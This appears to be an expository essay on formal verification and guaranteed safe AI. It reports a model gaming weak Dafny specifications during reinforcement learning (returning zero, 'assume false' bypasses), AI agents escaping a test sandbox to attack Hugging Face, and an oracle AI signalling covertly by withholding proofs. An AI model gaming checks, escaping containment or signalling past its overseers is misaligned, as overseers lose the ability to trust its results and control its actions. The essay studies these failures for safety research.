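- Each symbol has the right number of rows.
- The next row always exists.
- For any symbol in use and any row, exactly one of that symbol's rows can lead to it.

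Swapping two rows would leave all four properties true but could make the decoder produce the wrong output. The theorem applies only when the program builds a table, so a program that always reported failure would satisfy it. The author also tested the program on three sample tables from the official description of the format. These tests would catch a program that always fails and probably most wrong row orders. None of the properties concerned speed, and the finished decoder was about ten times slower than the standard one.

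Training a model to pass such checks can make it exploit weak specifications. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs. Each task included a `requires` clause defining what the program may assume about its input and an `ensures` clause defining what must be true of its output. The model received a full reward if Dafny proved the program correct and a partial reward if the program compiled but failed the check.

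On 265 problems not used in training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. This does not mean that the model solved 58.1% of them, because programs could earn partial rewards. Tan examined the model's answers to five of these problems and found programs that passed without solving the intended task. The specification for one problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, so the model's program always returned zero.

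In another problem, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. That program is correct and fails only as a programming exercise. Somebody who needed the calculation might be happy with it, whereas the cowbell program is useless. Five problems are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from either shortcut.

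Tan's training software already blocked some cruder tricks. A model could write `assume false` in a Dafny program, which lets the solver prove anything after that line, or add an instruction to skip the check. It could also weaken the `ensures` clause or add a `requires` clause that no input satisfies. The software looked for the bypass commands and compared both clauses with the originals. In a later run, it gave a negative reward for these tricks, but neither the checks nor the penalty helps if the original specification is too weak.

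Tan therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of tasks on how well the specification matched the problem, how much of the solution the specification gave away and how hard the task was. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed the filter. In a new training run on these tasks, the average reward on problems held back for evaluation reached 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filter had removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, so the lower scores do not measure how much gaming had occurred before.

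A larger model did better when it could use the checker's error messages to revise its program up to three times. Training raised the share of filtered tasks it solved from 9.7% to 31.1%. In Lean, Tan had the model divide each problem into parts and repair failed proofs, without changing the model itself. This method raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% with simple repairs to 69.2%, and solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks from a larger benchmark, VERINA. Results were still weak on tasks from curve25519-dalek, the cryptographic library for which CryptoProver wrote proofs. The Dafny models were small by 2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

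Tan's filter relies on a language model's judgment, and models were often wrong when they reviewed Lean translations. It would take little extra work to try a few trivial programs on each specification, such as one that returns zero or an empty list, and have a person examine any specification that one of them satisfies. This would catch the cowbell problem but would probably miss the sorting specification that accepts 1, 2, 3, 3.

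## Where a sound checker cannot be built

Adding the missing condition would have repaired the cowbell specification. Other tasks are hard to check for reasons that a more careful specification would not remove. Logic limits what any checker can decide, a proof about a physical system depends on a model of that system, many goals have no formal definition, and most neural networks in use are too large for existing proof methods.

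### What undecidability rules out

No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved an equivalent result in 1936. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Given the text of any program, H would report whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H on whatever program text it receives. D loops forever if H reports that the program stops, and otherwise stops at once. When D receives its own text, H's report about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

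Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to nearly everything people want to know about what a program computes. If a property depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

Sorting correctly is one such property. Let e be any program. A programmer can write a new program that receives a list, runs e, ignores the result and then sorts the list. This new program sorts correctly if e stops and never returns anything if e runs forever. A perfect test for sorting programs would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, which Turing's result rules out.

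A sound checker can still exist, since one that rejects every program is sound, though useless. But a sound checker that always finishes must reject infinitely many correct programs. If it rejected only finitely many, we could list them in a table and have the checker accept them too, which would make it both sound and complete. Rice's theorem rules that out.

Engineers can usually work within this limit. Suppose a program takes a positive whole number, follows the Collatz steps until it reaches 1, and returns 1. Replacing it with a program that returns 1 immediately preserves its behavior if and only if the Collatz conjecture is true, so a checker that cannot settle the conjecture has to reject the replacement. But nobody needs the longer program, and an engineer whose program is too hard to check can often write it another way.

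### An exploit needs one example, and safety needs a proof

Kang and Kim use the same theory to explain why searches with a checker seem to help mathematicians more than people who defend computers. They compare OpenAI's October release of proofs with an incident in July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases a model proposed candidates and a program checked them. Lean accepted or rejected the proofs, and the exploits either worked against the target or did not.

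Let R(a, w) be a check that a computer can always finish, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. Two kinds of statement follow from it:

- Some w passes the check. Logicians call this a Σ₁ statement. "This theorem has a proof" is an example, and a single proof settles it.
- Every w fails the check. This is a Π₁ statement. "This program has no exploit" is an example, and no list of failed attacks settles it, unless the list covers every possible attack.

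A single success is enough for a mathematician searching for a proof or an attacker searching for an exploit. A defender hopes that no exploit exists. A search can disprove this by finding one, but finding none does not prove it. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment before July, but the agents got out by combining weaknesses that no test had covered.

A better proposer does not change this. Kang and Kim consider any computable method for generating candidates and any computable rule for when to give up. If no program can decide which problems have an answer, the search will give up on infinitely many problems that have one. The table argument proves this too, since a program could correct a finite number of mistakes by looking them up in a table. A more capable model will find more exploits or proofs within the same budget, but a failed search still doesn't show whether an answer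 exists.

If tests are random samples of the situations a system will meet, passing a million with no failures gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, so that a million passed tests give no more assurance than ten, which is too strict as an account of evidence. But the bound may not hold when attackers choose the inputs or conditions change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make an earlier safety record less reliable.

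Strictly speaking, undecidability doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so a checker could in principle examine them all. But just 300 bits give about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A finite set of tests is a proof only if someone has shown that it covers every case, as AlphaDev's 13 ordering patterns do.

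### What a safety proof depends on

No method works for every program, but people can prove that some programs are safe, usually by finding an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the run. Suppose a controller keeps a counter that starts at 0, and each step either adds 2 or subtracts 4. The machine breaks if the counter reaches 7. Both kinds of step keep the counter even, and 7 is odd, so the machine never breaks, however long it runs.

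Some safe programs have no such proof. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in standard set theory, ZFC, and deletes a file if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program never deletes the file. But proving within ZFC that the program never deletes the file would amount to proving ZFC's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

When a proof does exist, Kang and Kim argue that the remaining risk moves to four places:

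- The checker might be unsound, as Lean's proof kernel was before the fixes of 2026.
- The logic might be inconsistent.
- The formal definition of safety might differ from what people mean by it.
- The model in the proof might not match the system that people deploy.

As far as the logic is concerned, a proof that a program is safe can be trusted if the theory is consistent. Suppose the theory proved that an unsafe program was safe. Some run of the program would end in a violation, and a step-by-step trace of that run would give a proof in the same theory that the program was unsafe, which is a contradiction. Consistency is a better assumption to rely on than a clean test record, because every proof in the theory depends on it and logicians have studied it for about a century.

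The last risk applies to security but not to pure mathematics, because a security proof is about a deployed system, which may not match the model used in the proof. In July, the tests of OpenAI's environment treated its package registry only as a way to download software, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. A proof based on that model of the registry could have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

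### A proof about a physical system is a proof about a model

The gap between model and reality is wider for machines that move. A car braking from speed v at a steady deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 meters a second and a deceleration of 8 meters per second squared, that is 25 meters. An engineer could prove that a car whose controller brakes 30 meters from a stationary obstacle never hits it. On ice, the deceleration might be only 2 meters per second squared, and the car would need 100 meters. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about the road would be false. Only measuring the road can establish that assumption, and each measurement covers one place at one time.

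The proof can allow for some uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in 10,000, this bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. However, ε has to come from data or expert judgment, so it carries the uncertainty that the proof was supposed to remove.

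Another option is for the model to assume less. It can allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at any speed up to a limit, rather than predict a path, and the proof then has to cover every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behavior, which nobody can predict with a model that is both accurate and understandable. A wider range of possibilities is more likely to include what really happens, but it leaves fewer plans that the checker can accept. If a car had to be safe whatever anybody nearby did, the checker would reject nearly every plan that moved the car.

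*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might stop being relevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor worry for most purposes. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that existing theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They acknowledge a more practical difficulty, that a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn by observation.

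### Goals that nobody has defined formally

Suppose a hospital wants a system that recommends the best treatment for each patient. A programmer might require at least a 95% chance that the patient is alive in 30 days, but a plan could meet this by keeping someone on a ventilator against their wishes. Requiring consent would exclude that plan, and a limit on pain would exclude others. The list of conditions for sorting was complete, because "the same items in ascending order" is exactly what people mean. Nobody has found a complete list for a patient's welfare, and two good doctors may disagree about the same patient.

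An honest answer is just as hard to specify. Requiring every sentence to be true would allow a system asked whether a used car has been in an accident to reply that it passed its inspection last month. Checking the stricter condition that the answer must not leave the buyer with a false belief requires a model of the buyer. A specification could instead forbid the system to assert anything it believes to be false. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out for the similar case of harmful advice, a checker would then need a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its inner workings.

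Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but harm is still a vague idea with disputed edge cases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that measurable substitutes for it are subject to Goodhart's Law. A proof would not solve this problem, because it would only confirm that the system satisfied the substitute.

A model could learn the specification from examples of human choices, but those choices often fit several explanations. A person who always carries an umbrella in the rain may hate getting wet or may like the umbrella, and someone who sees them only on rainy days cannot tell which. Dalrymple and colleagues note that for most sources of data, even an infinite amount would not identify a person's preferences uniquely. A specification can also use a neural network to recognize a concept such as "injured person". The checker can then be sound with respect to the network's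 outputs, but a strong search may find plans that the network misclassifies.

Some tasks allow a narrower specification that is good enough. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a car's camera software recognizes pedestrians correctly. Engineers can still specify that the car must keep a certain distance from any person, because distance is measurable. A safety condition for the whole car can therefore be formal even when one of its parts has no specification. However, the proof needs an assumption about how often or in what way the camera software fails.

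### What proofs about neural networks cover

The most common target for neural-network verification is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For a network f, an input x and a distance ε, the specification is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within ε of x

where f gives the network's chosen label. For a photograph, this might mean that changing each pixel by up to 1% never changes the label.

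A checker can propagate ranges through the network instead of trying every input. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron computes the larger of x and 0, another computes the larger of −x and 0, and the network adds the results. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the checker bounds the sum between 0 and 2. The sum never exceeds 1, however, because the two outputs are never both positive. If the specification requires a sum of at most 1.5, the checker, though sound, rejects a correct network.

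The checker can get the exact answer by treating positive and negative x as separate cases. But each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce about 10^15 cases. Practical tools use ranges where they are good enough and split cases elsewhere.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an online summary of the field, puts the limit for verifying properties such as local robustness at about one million neurons in specialized cases. This secondhand figure is only a rough guide, because the difficulty also depends on the network's design, the size of ε and how the network was trained. It also can't be compared directly with the size of a language model, which is usually given in parameters. Connecting 1,000 neurons to each of 1,000 others takes a million parameters, and AlphaProof's network has three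 billion.

Even with a fast checker for very large networks, we would still have to specify what it should prove. Robustness isn't enough, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust but usually wrong. For language, it isn't clear what should count as a small change, since adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the right answer. Proofs of robustness around particular inputs also don't cover inputs far from them.

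In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research program that she directs, Nora Ammann writes that it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She suggests searching for a certificate instead. Suppose a controller halves a grid's deviation x from its target at each step. Then x² falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the deviation can never grow, and this one inequality covers every possible run. For complicated controllers, a search can train a second network whose output serves as the certificate in place of x². A checker then has to confirm only that this output always falls, which is often much easier than proving stability directly, although the result still depends on the model of the grid.

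Proving anything about the network is often unnecessary. Nobody has verified AlphaProof's network, and nobody needs to, because Lean checks each proof it produces. This approach works for any system whose outputs a checker can verify before anyone acts on them. It is harder to use for a system that talks with people or makes decisions many times a second.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this arrangement to AI systems that act in the world. Their position paper, which has 17 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a family of approaches that it calls guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a checker produces evidence that the system satisfies the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof,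 but it can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
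| Specification | None | Handwritten conditions for limited properties | Everything that people might want in any situation |
| Checker | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The examples in the paper differ greatly in difficulty. One is translating a C program into Rust. The original program supplies most of the specification, as it does for a superoptimizer, and the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is a medical system with a world model of the human body, whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments. This specification describes an aim, and a checker could not use it in this form.

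In addition to the proof, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if the world stops matching the model. A car on ice, for example, could detect that its wheels were slipping and slow down. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, so that the proof has to cover only that period.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only route to general AI that people can be sure of controlling, because even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Under their proposal, powerful programs would have to carry proofs that they met agreed specifications, and computer chips would not run any program without one. Laboratories that make DNA and factories that make chips would follow similar rules,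 so an attacker would have to get past a check at every stage. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose a related scheme in which an AI system returns each answer with a machine-checkable proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that neural networks discover useful algorithms and that other tools then turn these into ordinary code with a proof, because they consider the inner workings of the networks too messy for formal verification. This would avoid the problem of scale if it worked, but it relies on the large assumption that people or machines can extract whatever makes a language model useful and rewrite it in a form that a checker can handle.

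They suggest starting with easier tasks, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which they describe as quite easy to specify. The condition may be easy to write, but a system that meets it would still admit someone who has stolen a password or worked it out from a timing leak.

### How ARIA's program changed

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI act only after checking that the action is safe.

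The program has since dropped that aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, wrote that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He expected ordinary models to acquire the necessary skills soon, so he no longer saw much value in paying a special team to develop AI for the program. According to Ammann, ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modeling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

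ARIA then canceled the next round of funding for physical applications, let existing projects finish, and made cybersecurity its priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their subjects include containing AI agents and protecting code used on Android devices. A later call for proposals, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security-critical software with proofs. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and the program is due to end in late 2027.

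ARIA's stated reasons for these changes were the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the changes don't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. They do move most of the new money to software, where the obstacles are smaller because the models are fairly exact and many security properties have formal definitions. Formal verification of software also has a good precedent in HACMS, an American military research program in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

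Ammann also writes that as AI takes over the work of proving, what people have to trust is concentrated in the specifications and assumptions. Part of her plan is therefore to develop ways to help people write and examine these, for instance by showing them unexpected cases that a specification allows. Another part is to study how groups with different interests could agree on an acceptable level of risk.

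### The dispute over how far checking can reach

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that it can cover the dangers people worry about most. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent, because they come with no formal guarantee against crashing even though companies have had strong reasons to prove them safe. Formal methods help engineers check parts of the software, but the model of the road remains approximate.

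Supporters reply that proofs used to require enormous expert labor, which AI is now replacing. The decompressor proofs that language models wrote support this claim. But reducing that labor helps only where it was the obstacle, and a proof can't determine how slippery a road is or what a pedestrian will do.

The argument is strongest in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that would screen DNA orders and accept a sequence only if its risk of harmful uses was below a set limit. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, compares asking for systems like this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what much of human DNA does, and predicting the effects of a new molecule may require quantum chemistry. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was close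 to the limit of what scientists could do, and a human body has tens of trillions of cells.

Tegmark and Omohundro also discuss DNA machines, and part of what they want is achievable. A machine could carry a proof that it never produces a sequence matching an official list of dangerous ones. Matching text against a list is an ordinary computation, so the specification is exact and the model is simple. The proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, since "cannot hurt anyone" has no formal definition. Screening is therefore useful only to the extent that biologists keep the list close to the full set of dangerous sequences. A stricter machine could be limited to sequences that experts had approved, but it would refuse a great deal of harmless research.

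Among other replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI could be dangerous only if it could plan reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker only has to predict the consequences of one plan that works, while proving that no exploit exists requires a model accurate enough for every plan the system might choose, including strange ones that nobody has observed.

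Dalrymple and colleagues' other main answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can object. This is an advantage, because a regulator can dispute a written assumption about braking distances. But proofs still depend on models more than tests do. A crash test uses a real car and a real wall, so nobody has to describe either in mathematics, though it does assume that future crashes will resemble the test. Each method covers some of the other's weaknesses, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using both.

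*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this cannot replace other work on AI safety, and that a company that built only verified tools would lose to competitors with more general systems. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that costs will fall once people can reuse specifications and proof methods for each new system. That is plausible for software, where thousands of programs need the same security properties, but less so for general assistants, whose tasks change with every user.

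### An AI that can only output proofs

Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes the idea of restricting an AI to checked outputs as far as it will go. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because she thinks it would be safer than one that acts. Bob objects that its answers could manipulate people, so she keeps adding restrictions. She seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon, tells it nothing about its hardware and limits each answer to a few bits.

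In her final version, people choose the theorems in advance. The AI submits its proofs to a checker, which outputs only a 1 or a 0. Thermite then destroys the checker, so nobody ever reads a proof. Bob agrees that this might be safe but complains that it is now useless.

The restriction works because the AI cannot get a 1 for a statement that has no proof, provided that the checker is sound. But the AI can still withhold proofs. If people submit 20 theorems and the AI could prove all of them, it could choose which ones to prove and so send any of about a million patterns of 1s and 0s, each of which would look like an honest mixture of successes and failures. A 0 therefore gives people little information, except perhaps about how hard the theorem is. A commenter on the page makes a similar point, that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

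No computer could be a full oracle, one that always reports correctly whether a proof exists. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains why, using the standard axioms for whole numbers. If a program stops, a record of its steps can be turned into a proof that it stops. If it never stops, the axioms cannot prove that it stops, because they prove only true statements of this kind. Somebody with a full oracle could therefore solve the halting problem, which no computer can do, by asking whether such a proof exists. Yudkowsky's machine is less powerful because it can report only the proofs it finds.

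Alice suggests using it on the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He concedes that the machine could put some areas of mathematics decades ahead. But he estimates that it would have saved the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works on AI risk, only a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking of the right theorems. An AI that also suggested theorems would be more useful, but it could influence how people designed later systems. Alpöge's announcement may have made Alice's example real, but it doesn't show how that would save the world.

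*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* collects ideas for better uses. One reader found only one of them plausible, and thought even that one would require a formal definition of "helpful, harmless, and honest". The oracle can't provide the definition, since people have to choose the theorem before they ask for a proof.

Bob, however, wants a use that would by itself protect the world from dangerous AI, and he dismisses general progress as one small contribution among many. By ordinary standards, many theorems are already worth proving. For example, Dalrymple has proposed a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems depend on. An engineer could write the firewall's code and ask the oracle to prove that it never lets an unauthorized message through. An answer of 1 would be valuable even if nobody saw the proof.

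ARIA's work on containing AI agents comes closer to what Bob wants. The oracle could help prove, for example, that an agent inside a certain sandbox can never send a message outside it, but people would have to describe every connection between the sandbox and the outside world. In July, they would have had to include the requests that the package registry could send.
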